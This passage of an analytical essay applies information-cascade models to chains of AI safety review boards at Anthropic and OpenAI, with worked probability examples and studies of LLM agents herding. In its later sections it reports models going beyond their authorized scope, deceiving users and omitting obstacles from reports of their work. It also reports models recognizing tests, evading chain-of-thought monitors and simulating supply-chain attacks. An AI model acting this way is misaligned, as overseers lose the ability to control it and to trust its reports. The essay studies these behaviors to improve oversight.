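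The comparison with people is rough. People listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and recommended songs. People could sample as many songs as they liked, but each agent had to pick exactly four. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12, the divergence shrank, although the main patterns remained. The human figures under strong influence also partly reflect a habit of choosing from the top of a list, which most of the models lacked. Hashemi and colleagues therefore think they may have understated the gap between models and people, and they call for a matched experiment with human participants. The comparison between models is more reliable because every model had the same task.

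### Four agents in a row

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues were much more pessimistic about capable models. In a position paper published in May 2026, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, they argued that larger models copy each other more. They had four agents judge loan applications one after another. The agents used the same model, but each was instructed to play a different role (regulator, data scientist, risk manager or consumer advocate). Each saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, including their decisions, reasons and confidence. The 5,760 applications were artificial and covered every combination of a few features, such as income and credit score.

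Agents using a model with 3 billion parameters agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected about 20 percent of errors. Agents using models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9 percent of the time and corrected less than 0.1 percent of errors. Bajaj and colleagues interpreted this as a near-total collapse of deliberation, in which later agents repeated the first agent's decision.

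High agreement alone doesn't show that the agents copied each other. Four copies of a capable model may agree on a simple application because they all judge it the same way. To measure copying, one would need to compare their agreement rate with the rate when they can't see each other's decisions. Results from different orders are better evidence. Bajaj and colleagues ran four agents using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, in all 24 possible orders. The approval rate ranged from 71.5 to 93.2 percent, depending only on the order. At least 1,250 applications must therefore have received different decisions in the two most extreme orders. If the agents in each order nearly always agreed, most of them must have reversed their verdicts on those applications between the two orders because of what they read from others.

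Bajaj and colleagues also claimed that sensitivity to order persists or grows in larger models, but their figures show it shrinking. The gap between the highest and lowest approval rates was 59 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model and about 21 for the two large ones. On this measure, the results point in the same direction as those of Hashemi and colleagues.

The two studies otherwise measure different things. Hashemi and colleagues compared each population with its own independent choices, so agreement that would have occurred anyway doesn't count as herding, whereas Bajaj and colleagues measured agreement without that comparison. In the song experiment an agent saw only a number beside each title, while in the loan experiment it read a colleague's full argument for approving or refusing. A capable model may ignore a popularity count and still find a well-written argument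 persuasive. The studies also cover different ranges of capability. Bajaj and colleagues compared models by size and reported full results for only three, none of them a reasoning model, so their results don't show how the kind of model that did best in the song experiment would behave.

Neither study tests an information cascade in the strict sense, because every agent could examine the same material and none had private evidence. Passing on full reasons should prevent a cascade when the reasons contain new evidence, but the loan agents' reasons were only interpretations of a file that everyone had. Neither study concerns safety review, so applying the results to automated reviewers of AI misbehavior, as the next section does, is an inference.

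The wording of a verdict also mattered. When an earlier agent meant to clear an applicant but used a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", the risk manager often read it as a warning, and refusals rose by 23 percent compared with neutral wording of the same data.

Bajaj and colleagues also had the four agents decide separately, then had a fifth agent, the judge, make the final decision from their opinions. This removed any effect of order and kept the information in each independent opinion, but the judge still had to be able to weigh the opinions. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the judge approved 98 percent of applications, including 95 percent of those with low credit scores. With Llama 3.1 70B, approvals rose from 75 percent for low scores to 90 percent for high ones.

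### Discussion, numbers and resistance to pressure

An experiment in which agents start with different answers comes closer to private evidence. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with discussions among groups of three language-model agents. The main task was a logic puzzle in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Everyone answered alone before the group discussion.

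Discussion raised the average score of both people and models. But the agents followed majorities more often than people did, settled on an answer earlier, and were less likely to bring up a card that only one of them had chosen. When exactly one agent had started with the right answer, the group ended up worse than that agent in about half the runs. Even when all three agents had started with the right answer, the average score fell by about a tenth because some abandoned it. Almost half of all human groups also finished below their best member's starting score, a higher share than in any of the groups of agents. The models were fairly small, and the largest had 32 billion parameters.

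The number of others who have made a choice can matter as much as the proportion. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model whether to share a political post after telling it how many of the accounts it followed had done so. When 2 out of 10 accounts had shared the post, the model shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 out of 100 had, it shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. The instructions told the model to maximize engagement, which favors sharing popular posts. Still, a model that responds to the raw number would give steadily more weight to a run of copied approvals as the run grew longer, which is the error called redundancy neglect.

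Training models to resist other agents may not be a complete answer. Hashemi and colleagues describe a comparison of 23 models by Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo (2026), who found that most methods of making a model resist wrong peers also made it less willing to accept correction from peers who were right. Reasoning improved both resistance and openness to correction on questions a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on tests of difficult science and factual recall.

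## Successive review boards judging one AI system

Several groups usually judge an AI system in turn before its developer releases it. How well the cascade models fit these reviews depends on whether later groups have their own evidence and on what they learn from earlier groups, such as a bare verdict, a summary or the full test results. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI developers, publish policies that cover some of these details.

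### The order of review at two developers

Anthropic's review centers on the *Risk Report*, a document on the dangers of its models that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets out who reads the report and when. OpenAI's procedure comes mainly from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause comparable economic damage.

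| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Experts on staff assess the risks and draft the Risk Report | Staff run automated tests and compile the results, with notes on how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report |
| Internal review | Colleagues comment on the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation |
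| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, read the report and the comments and decide | Company leadership receives the recommendation and decides |
| Board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, receive the decision, the report and the internal comments | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision |
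| Outsiders | In some cases, an external reviewer reads a nearly complete report and publishes a commentary | Outside experts may test the model or advise the Safety Advisory Group |

Anthropic's Risk Reports have to contain the test results and the reasoning behind the conclusions, so the board knows more than the third referee in the journal example, who knew only of two rejections. But the executives have already decided by the time the board reads the report. The board and the trust have to give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Following those companies would not be a cascade, because their releases change how much difference one more risky system would make but aren't evidence that the system is safe.

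An external reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board does and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic eventually wants the external review finished before the board considers the report, but doesn't yet require this, so the reviewer starts work knowing that the chief executive has approved the report. The report also covers models that customers are already using, so the review usually comes too late to affect their release.

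Anthropic requires an external review only when the report covers a model that can automate much of AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Under changes Anthropic made in April, the trust can also request one (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. This could expose a bad argument, but a reviewer who runs no new tests may not notice a flawed test.

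Some of the evidence is also hard to write down. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out had become difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. People who read such an assessment learn the conclusion and the stated reasons, but not everything that influenced the assessor. The rest remains private evidence, in the sense used in cascade models.

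At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group sees test results and can ask for more, including attacks by human experts and laboratory studies. Its recommendation then goes to the company's leaders, who are in much the same position as the later referees if they read only that. The board committee also depends on a summary. In 2024, OpenAI announced that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so it hears about the evidence from the people whose decisions it oversees. Its members may still be able to ask good questions. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

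OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, requires staff to record why they consider a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. A later reviewer can check whether any of those conditions has arisen, which is more useful than knowing only that someone approved the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. The approval for internal use is therefore already on record when reviewers consider public release.

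These arrangements are changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had moved the team responsible for testing dangerous capabilities into other groups. If that second-hand account is right, the move affects who produces the evidence at the start of the chain.

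### Refusals and reversals

Reviewers don't approve everything. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said the model fell short on staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done. CBS did not report which group made the decision.

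New evidence can also change an earlier judgment. OpenAI first said that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI reported that it had gathered more evidence, run further tests and concluded that the model did meet that level.

In both cases, reviewers responded to the test results, which people in a cascade would not do. But in both, the company chose caution and explained its decision publicly. If a group had approved a model despite worrying test results because an earlier group had approved it, outsiders would have seen only another approval.

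### Assessors inside the company

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named another set of judges, the outside organizations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would examine its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them training and evaluation data, source code, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs. These assessors can therefore study raw material and run their own tests.

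Reviewers are more limited in what they can pass on. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo, which has six people working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove information just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Later readers may therefore get a conclusion without all the evidence behind it.

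Critics wanted the assessors to have more access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had narrow assignments, only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

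In a cascade, talking to reviewers may be one of the few ways to learn that someone approved despite unfavorable results.

### One approval is enough

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their standards in words, so the numbers in this example are only an illustration. Suppose five boards judge one AI system in turn, and each runs its own tests, which are 70 percent accurate. Before any tests, the probability that the system's misbehavior is acceptable is 95 percent, perhaps because similar systems have caused little trouble. The boards require a probability of 90 percent for approval because a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Each board sees the earlier boards' verdicts but not their test results, and any refusal is final.

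The first board starts at odds of 19 to 1 that the system is acceptable. An unfavorable test result multiplies the odds by 3/7, to about 8.1 to 1, a probability of 89.1 percent. This is just below the bar, so the board refuses approval. A favorable result raises the probability to 97.8 percent, and the board approves. Its verdict therefore reveals its test result.

If the first board approves, the second starts at 97.8 percent. An unfavorable result would cancel the first board's favorable one and return the second board to 95 percent, which is still above the bar, so the second board approves whatever its tests show. The third, fourth and fifth boards know this and do the same. A single approval is therefore enough to start a cascade here, whereas the basic model, with a prior of one half, required a lead of two verdicts.

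One approval is enough to start a cascade because the boards would have released the system without any tests. An unfavorable result after one approval only returns a board to the prior, which is above the bar. If the prior were 85 percent, which is below the bar, a second board with an unfavorable result would refuse, so a cascade would need two approvals. Review chains are therefore most vulnerable when everyone already expects the system to pass.

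The public belief stays at 97.8 percent after all five approvals, so there is about a 1 in 45 chance that the released system is unacceptable. A reader who treated the five approvals as five favorable test results would put that chance at about 1 in 1,300.

An outside evaluator who joins late faces the same obstacle. After one informative approval and any number of approvals that copy it, a single unfavorable test result can bring the probability below 90 percent only if the test's accuracy is above about 83 percent. Two independent unfavorable results from tests with 70 percent accuracy would also be enough. But if the evaluator mistook four earlier approvals for four independent results, a single test would need an accuracy above 98 percent. Deep access could therefore make a late evaluator's evidence strong enough to matter, unless the evaluator gives the earlier approvals far too much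 weight.

### Three designs for five boards

When later boards can see earlier verdicts and a refusal is final, the first board's tests determine the outcome. Their result is misleading 30 percent of the time, whether the system is acceptable or not, so the process blocks 30 percent of acceptable systems and passes 30 percent of unacceptable ones. The outcome would be the same if the other four boards didn't exist.

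Suppose instead that the five boards decide without knowing each other's verdicts, and that any refusal still blocks release. Each board starts at 95 percent and approves only if its own result is favorable. An unacceptable system passes only if all five results are misleading, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. But an acceptable system passes only if all five results are right, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or 16.8 percent, so the boards block the other 83.2 percent of acceptable systems.

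In the third design, the boards pool their test results and make one decision. With three favorable results and two unfavorable, the probability that the system is acceptable is 97.8 percent, and they approve it. With two favorable and three unfavorable, the probability is 89.1 percent, and they refuse. Their decision therefore follows the majority of the results, which is wrong 16.3 percent of the time, whether or not the system is acceptable.

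To compare the designs, suppose 1,000 systems go through each one, 950 of them acceptable and 50 not. The approval bar implies that blocking an acceptable system does one unit of harm and releasing an unacceptable one does nine.

| Design | Unacceptable system passes | Acceptable system blocked | Harm per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything without review | 100% | 0% | 450 |
| Visible verdicts, any refusal final | 30% | 30% | 420 |
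| Five blind boards, any refusal final | 0.24% | 83.2% | 791 |
| Pooled test results | 16.3% | 16.3% | 228 |

By the boards' own standard, five boards with visible verdicts do barely better than no review. The blind boards do much worse than no review because they block so many acceptable systems. Pooling roughly halves the harm and works better as more boards join, whereas adding boards with visible verdicts changes nothing.

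The ranking depends on how bad a wrong approval is. If an unacceptable system could kill thousands of people, nine to one may be far too low. But boards that pooled their results could also set a higher bar. They would require all five results to be favorable, and so reach the same decisions as the blind boards, only if a wrong approval did more than about 240 times the harm of a wrong refusal. Below that ratio, the blind boards block systems that the pooled boards would release.

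Blind review is also difficult to arrange in a chain. If any refusal stops the process, a board that receives the file knows that every earlier board approved, even if nobody tells it. To keep the boards blind, the developer would have to send the system to all five at once, or send every system through the whole chain whatever the verdicts.

### A slightly stronger prior

In this example, the first board's evidence affects its decision only because the prior is low enough. The board refuses after an unfavorable result only if its odds fall below 9 to 1, which requires prior odds below 21 to 1, or a probability below about 95.5 percent.

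If the prior is 96 percent instead of 95, an unfavorable result lowers the first board's estimate to 91.1 percent, which is still above the bar, so it approves. Every later board does the same. The five boards therefore release every system, acceptable or not, even if each runs its tests conscientiously. Raising the prior by one percentage point increases an unacceptable system's chance of passing from 30 to 100 percent.

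Hiding the verdicts doesn't help in this case. Each blind board also starts at 96 percent and approves even after an unfavorable result, so the blind boards release everything too. Pooling the results still helps somewhat, because several unfavorable results together can outweigh the prior even though one alone can't. The boards would then refuse if at most one of the five results were favorable, which would let through 47 percent of unacceptable systems and block only 3 percent of acceptable ones.

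The source of a prior of 95 or 96 percent therefore matters a lot. If the prior comes from approvals of earlier models, which the next section discusses, it may rest on less evidence than it seems to.

### When boards vote as a committee

So far, each board has tried to make its own verdict as accurate as possible. Members of a committee may care only about the final decision, which can change how they should vote. A vote affects the decision only if the other votes leave it open, so a careful member asks what the evidence would look like in that case.

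Suppose the five boards vote in turn, again with a prior of 95 percent, and the system needs three approvals. The first two boards follow their own tests and approve, which raises the public belief to 99.0 percent. The third board gets an unfavorable result, which lowers its own estimate to 97.8 percent. If it cared only about its own vote being right, it would approve.

But the third board's refusal can block the system only if the last two boards also refuse. If those boards follow their own tests too, their refusals would mean two favorable results and three unfavorable ones, and the probability would be 89.1 percent. The third board should want the system blocked in the one situation where its vote matters, so it refuses. If either of the last two boards gets a favorable result, the system passes anyway and the refusal does no harm.

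Every board can reason like this and vote according to its own tests, whatever the earlier votes were. The system then passes if at least three results are favorable, exactly as it would if the boards pooled their results. Each error rate is 16.3 percent, even though boards see only the verdicts of earlier boards, not their results. In *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (2000), the economists Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved a more general result: if a shared voting rule that uses each voter's evidence is stable when everyone votes at once, it is also stable when they vote in sequence and see the earlier votes.

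The same reasoning fails when any refusal is final. A board's approval then matters only if all the others approve. Suppose the second board expects the third, fourth and fifth to approve whatever their tests show. It learns nothing new from the fact that its vote matters, because it already knows the first board approved. Even if its own test result is unfavorable, it is 95 percent confident in the system, so it approves.

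In this example, no other way of voting under that rule does less harm than having only the first board follow its tests, which results in 420 units of harm per thousand systems. If two boards follow their tests, a system needs two favorable results to pass. Fewer unacceptable systems get through, but the boards block 51 percent of the acceptable ones, and the total harm rises to 525 units. Because the rule lets the later boards use their evidence only to block a system, they are right to ignore it.

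Cascades can return even when three approvals are enough. In *Herding with Collective Preferences* (2012), Ali and Navin Kartik showed that voters who all care about the collective outcome can still settle into voting for whatever their evidence and the earlier votes make more likely, which produces cascades.

Suppose the first of the five boards has approved and everyone expects the rest to approve regardless of their tests. The second board gets an unfavorable result. If it refuses, the other three will approve anyway, so its refusal won't change the outcome. Even if its vote were decisive, it would learn nothing from the later votes, because those boards are not using their tests. Its estimate would stay at 95 percent, and it would approve. Each board has good reason to copy because it expects the others to copy.

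In this pattern, a cascade of approval starts when approvals lead by one, and a cascade of refusal starts when refusals lead by two. After five votes, the boards pass 37.6 percent of unacceptable systems and block 12.2 percent of acceptable ones. The harm is 285 units per thousand systems, compared with 228 when every board votes according to its own tests. The two cases differ only in what the boards expect of each other.

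### Which case a chain of boards resembles

Under the review procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI, executives decide without counting votes, and other groups advise them beforehand or oversee them afterwards. An oversight committee that receives a decision has no reason to consider how its refusal might combine with those of two later boards. An external reviewer publishes a commentary under its own name, so it has a reason to care whether its judgment turns out to be right. Both the committee and the reviewer resemble the people in the basic model, or the voters in Ali and Kartik's pattern, more than they resemble voters who keep using their evidence because they reason as if their vote were decisive.

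The members of the Safety Advisory Group read the same reports and can discuss them before making a recommendation. If they share their doubts, they come close to pooling their evidence. Information is more likely to be lost when one group passes its conclusion to another, such as when leaders receive a recommendation, a board committee hears a briefing or outsiders read a redacted report.

In other respects, the five-board example overstates how much evidence a real chain contains. Each of its boards runs independent tests, while the executives and board members at these companies mostly read what others have found. If they run no tests, they have no results of their own to ignore, and the only evidence their approvals add is their judgment of the reports. Five approvals may then rest on one team's tests, even without a cascade. OpenAI has moved toward recording more than verdicts. In September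 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement-learning run continues, ideally a full argument backed by evidence. OpenAI says it is working toward that standard.

Applying the cascade models to these reviews is still an inference. In their loan experiment with AI agents, Bajaj and colleagues count a cascade when the earlier positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the application does. That definition could also be used for people. To apply it to a chain of boards, a developer would need to know what each board's own evidence had shown before it saw the earlier verdicts, and the published policies don't require boards to record that.

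## When earlier releases become the evidence for the next one

The five boards in the previous section began with a 95 percent prior that the misbehavior was acceptable. A prior like that often comes from earlier releases. Suppose all five boards approve a model, and the developer later asks them to review a successor that misbehaves in the same way. The earlier approvals make the boards more confident that the misbehavior is acceptable, although four of the five approvals added no evidence.

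### One test result, counted five times

Only the first board's approval is evidence, so the correct prior for the successor is the 97.8 percent calculated earlier. Redundancy neglect carries over from one model to the next when someone treats the five approvals as five favorable test results and starts from 99.92 percent instead. That puts the chance that the behavior is unacceptable at less than 0.08 percent, which is nearly thirty times too low.

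The table shows how each reading affects the successor's review if tests are again 70 percent accurate and the approval bar is still 90 percent.

| Reading of the five approvals | Prior for the successor | Chance that it is unacceptable | Independent unfavorable results needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favorable result (correct) | 97.8% | 1 in 45 | 2 |
| Five favorable results | 99.92% | 1 in 1,315 | 6 |

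If boards see only each other's verdicts, the new tests don't affect those verdicts, even when boards interpret the earlier approvals correctly. The successor's first board is in the same position as the first model's second board, so it approves even after an unfavorable result, and the other boards follow. The same happens with the third and fourth models. After four models, there are twenty approvals on record, and someone who counted them as independent would put the risk at about 1 in 435 million. The risk would still be 1 in 45, because all twenty approvals depend on one board's tests of the first model.

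### Whether the approval carries over

The example so far assumes that the successor behaves exactly like the model before it, but in practice new training may have changed the behavior. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it has, and that changed behavior is acceptable only 80 percent of the time. Boards that read the record correctly then start from an estimate of 0.8 × 97.8 + 0.2 × 80, or about 94.2 percent. An unfavorable result lowers the first board's estimate to 87.5 percent, and it refuses. Boards that count five favorable results start from 95.9 percent. An unfavorable result lowers the first board's estimate only to 91 percent, so the double counting leads it to approve.

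A successor can also do more damage with the same behavior. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tested both on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine. The newer model ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for the older one. A tendency to act outside its authorized scope is more dangerous in the more skilled model, even if it occurs no more often.

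In the cascade models, greater danger raises the confidence a board needs to approve. If a wrong approval did 24 times the harm of a wrong refusal, instead of nine times, the board would need to be 96 percent confident instead of 90. A board that was 97.8 percent confident would then refuse after an unfavorable result, which would lower its confidence to 95 percent. An old approval therefore shows only that the behavior was judged acceptable in an AI model with the old abilities.

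Earlier releases can also supply real evidence, because people use the models. Suppose an unacceptable model had a 50 percent chance of causing visible trouble within a year, and an acceptable one had none. A year without visible trouble would double the odds that the model was acceptable, raising the probability from 97.8 percent to 98.9 percent. But if only 2 percent of unacceptable models caused trouble that anyone noticed, a quiet year would hardly change the estimate. Deceptive behavior may be closer to the second case, since users don't notice a successful deception.

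### Remembering the decision and forgetting the reason

An organization that looks back at its own decisions can be in much the same position as a referee who knows only of earlier rejections. Hirshleifer and Welch (2002), in *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, modeled a person or firm that remembers what it did but not why. They found that in a stable environment, forgetting makes the firm more likely to keep its old policy than it would be with full recall, which they call inertia. In a volatile environment, forgetting can make the firm less likely to keep it, which they call impulsiveness.

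An example with invented numbers shows how one kind of forgetting can have opposite effects. Suppose a developer started from even odds and approved some behavior. Half of such approvals rested on strong tests, which are right 90 percent of the time, and half on weak tests, which are right 60 percent of the time. A new test, right 70 percent of the time, now comes out unfavorable. The bar for approval is a probability of one half. In the volatile case, there is a 30 percent chance that the behavior has changed so much that the old tests are no longer informative, which would return the odds to even before the new test is counted. The table gives the probability that the behavior is acceptable after the new test, and the resulting decision.

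| Environment | Remembers strong tests | Remembers weak tests | Remembers only the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 79%, keeps approving | 39%, reverses | 56%, keeps approving |
| Volatile | 60%, keeps approving | 36%, reverses | 47%, reverses |

With full recall, the developer reverses its decision when the old tests were weak and keeps it when they were strong. Without the reasons, it has to treat every old approval as based on average evidence. In the stable case, average evidence outweighs the new test, so the developer keeps approvals it should have reversed. In the volatile case it doesn't, so the developer reverses approvals that had good support.

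The same applies to refusals and safeguards. Staff who know that their company restricts a model, but not which test result led to the restriction, may keep the restriction long after it has stopped being useful, or drop it after one good result. Which mistake is more likely depends on how much each model differs from the one before. A minor update is closer to the stable case, and a new generation is closer to the volatile one. Hirshleifer and Welch also concluded that organizational routines should matter more in stable environments.

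The model describes people and firms in general, so applying it to AI developers is an inference. The remedy it suggests is to record the evidence behind a decision along with the decision, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly requires. Records help only if someone reads them, and a developer that breaks up a testing team may lose the people who know what the old tests could and couldn't detect.

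### Comparisons with the last model

Developers often present a new model by comparing it with one already on the market. These comparisons can provide new evidence or repeat an old judgment, and one document may include both kinds.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, described the safety measures for the new models as "largely the same" as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That may well be accurate, but it doesn't show that safeguards designed for one model are enough for the next. A reader who wants the reasons has to go back to the two earlier cards and judge whether those reasons still apply.

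OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra side by side with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. Sol, without the safeguards used in production, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

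These results are new, not conclusions carried over from an earlier review. OpenAI also warned against comparing scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change. A reviewer who relied on the figures in Sol's original card could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model, so rerunning the older model makes sense.

Still, a comparison shows only which model is safer. To conclude that a model is safe enough to release because it is safer than Sol, a reviewer needs some reason to think Sol was acceptable. If that reason is that the company released Sol, the reviewer is relying on the old approval again. The 48 percent figure is a reason to doubt that Sol was acceptable. Sol was already in use when OpenAI published the figure, so customers had been using a model with a weakness that the new test revealed.

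If Astra were at least as safe as Sol in every respect, it would be at least as likely to be acceptable. But OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor. Monitors look for signs of misbehavior in a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations. Astra was therefore safer than Sol on some tests and less safe on others, so ranking the two models could not settle whether to release it.

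GPT-6.2 Astra continued the pattern. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. He argues that tests become more misleading as models become more capable, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. This is his opinion, but the more frequent signs of test recognition are a reason to take it seriously.

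So two releases in a row were each harder to monitor than the model before, at least on some tests. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide the total decline. Suppose monitors catch 90 percent of attempted sabotage, and reviewers accept a 3 percent relative decline per model as minor. After ten models, the monitors would catch about 66 percent, a drop nobody would have approved in one step. This is closer to the normalization of deviance than to a cascade, because the reviewers know the results but their standard shifts. Measuring every model against a fixed requirement would avoid the problem.

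OpenAI has taken some steps that limit carry-over from earlier releases. Astra-class models now have to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives GPT-6.1 Terra its own sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, respect for warnings and deceptive interactions with users. Readers therefore don't have to rely on Astra's approval, even though the word "addendum" suggests that Terra is only a minor variant.

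### A successor that failed the comparison

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case against a cascade from one model to the next. OpenAI shelved it in September 2026, after planning to put it into ChatGPT and Codex in October, weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Rai (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the report did not name. The model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

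Mint reported that the new model was less prone to "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. It also reported that OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stayed within its limits. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Approval of the earlier model was therefore a poor guide to the new one, because the change that made the product more useful also changed the behavior under review.

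OpenAI treated the predecessor as a standard that the successor had to meet, so the new results made a difference. This is easy to confuse with treating the earlier release as evidence that the new model is probably fine, which raises the prior. Requiring the new model to do at least as well as the last one still depends on the last one having been acceptable, but it lets a bad test result block a release.

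GPT-6.2 Astra makes the case less clear-cut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released it on November 17, after using the time to establish stronger safeguards. Jain had faulted GPT-6.1 partly for how it reported its work to users, and GPT-6.2 was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. OpenAI may have released GPT-6.2 anyway because the decline was smaller, because the model was much better at staying within its authorized scope, or because the company had become more willing to accept this kind of failure. Results for all three models on the same tests would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI tightened the refusal limits after finding that GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak, and Infobae reported that OpenAI was investigating why the models left out obstacles.

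### When a rival has already released

A rival's release can affect a company's own release decision in three ways. It may be evidence, if the rival tested its system and found the misbehavior tolerable. It may change the consequences of releasing, because people who want to misuse a powerful system can already get one elsewhere. It may also create commercial pressure, because customers can switch to the rival. Only the evidence can start an information cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues call the other two *payoff externalities*, where one party's choice changes what another gains from making the same choice. They point out that these can make people behave alike even if nobody learns anything.

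OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework focused on this clause.

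The clause is based on consequences, since a restriction on one system prevents less harm if an unrestricted equivalent is available. It does not treat the rival's release as evidence of safety. A company that releases a dangerous system without safeguards gives others little reason to think safeguards are unnecessary. The conditions do not mention commercial pressure, but it could affect how OpenAI applies them. A company losing customers to a less restricted rival has an interest in finding that its own adjustment would add little risk, and under the clause it makes that assessment itself.

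If several developers had clauses like this, one careless release could lower requirements across the industry. Each developer could correctly say that its own adjustment added little to the total risk, but none would have learned anything new about whether the systems were safe.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. PC Gamer quoted the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science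 officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which remained in the July version.

Anthropic, too, does not argue that rivals' releases are evidence that powerful models are safe. It assumes that some rivals are careless, which would make the overall situation more dangerous. The argument is again about consequences, but here the consequences and the commercial interest favor the same choice. A company that stops developing its models loses both its influence on safety and its customers, so outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which loss counted for more. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the honesty of the change but concluded that Anthropic had basically replaced hard barriers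 to release with arguments it finds reasonable.

### What a release under pressure shows

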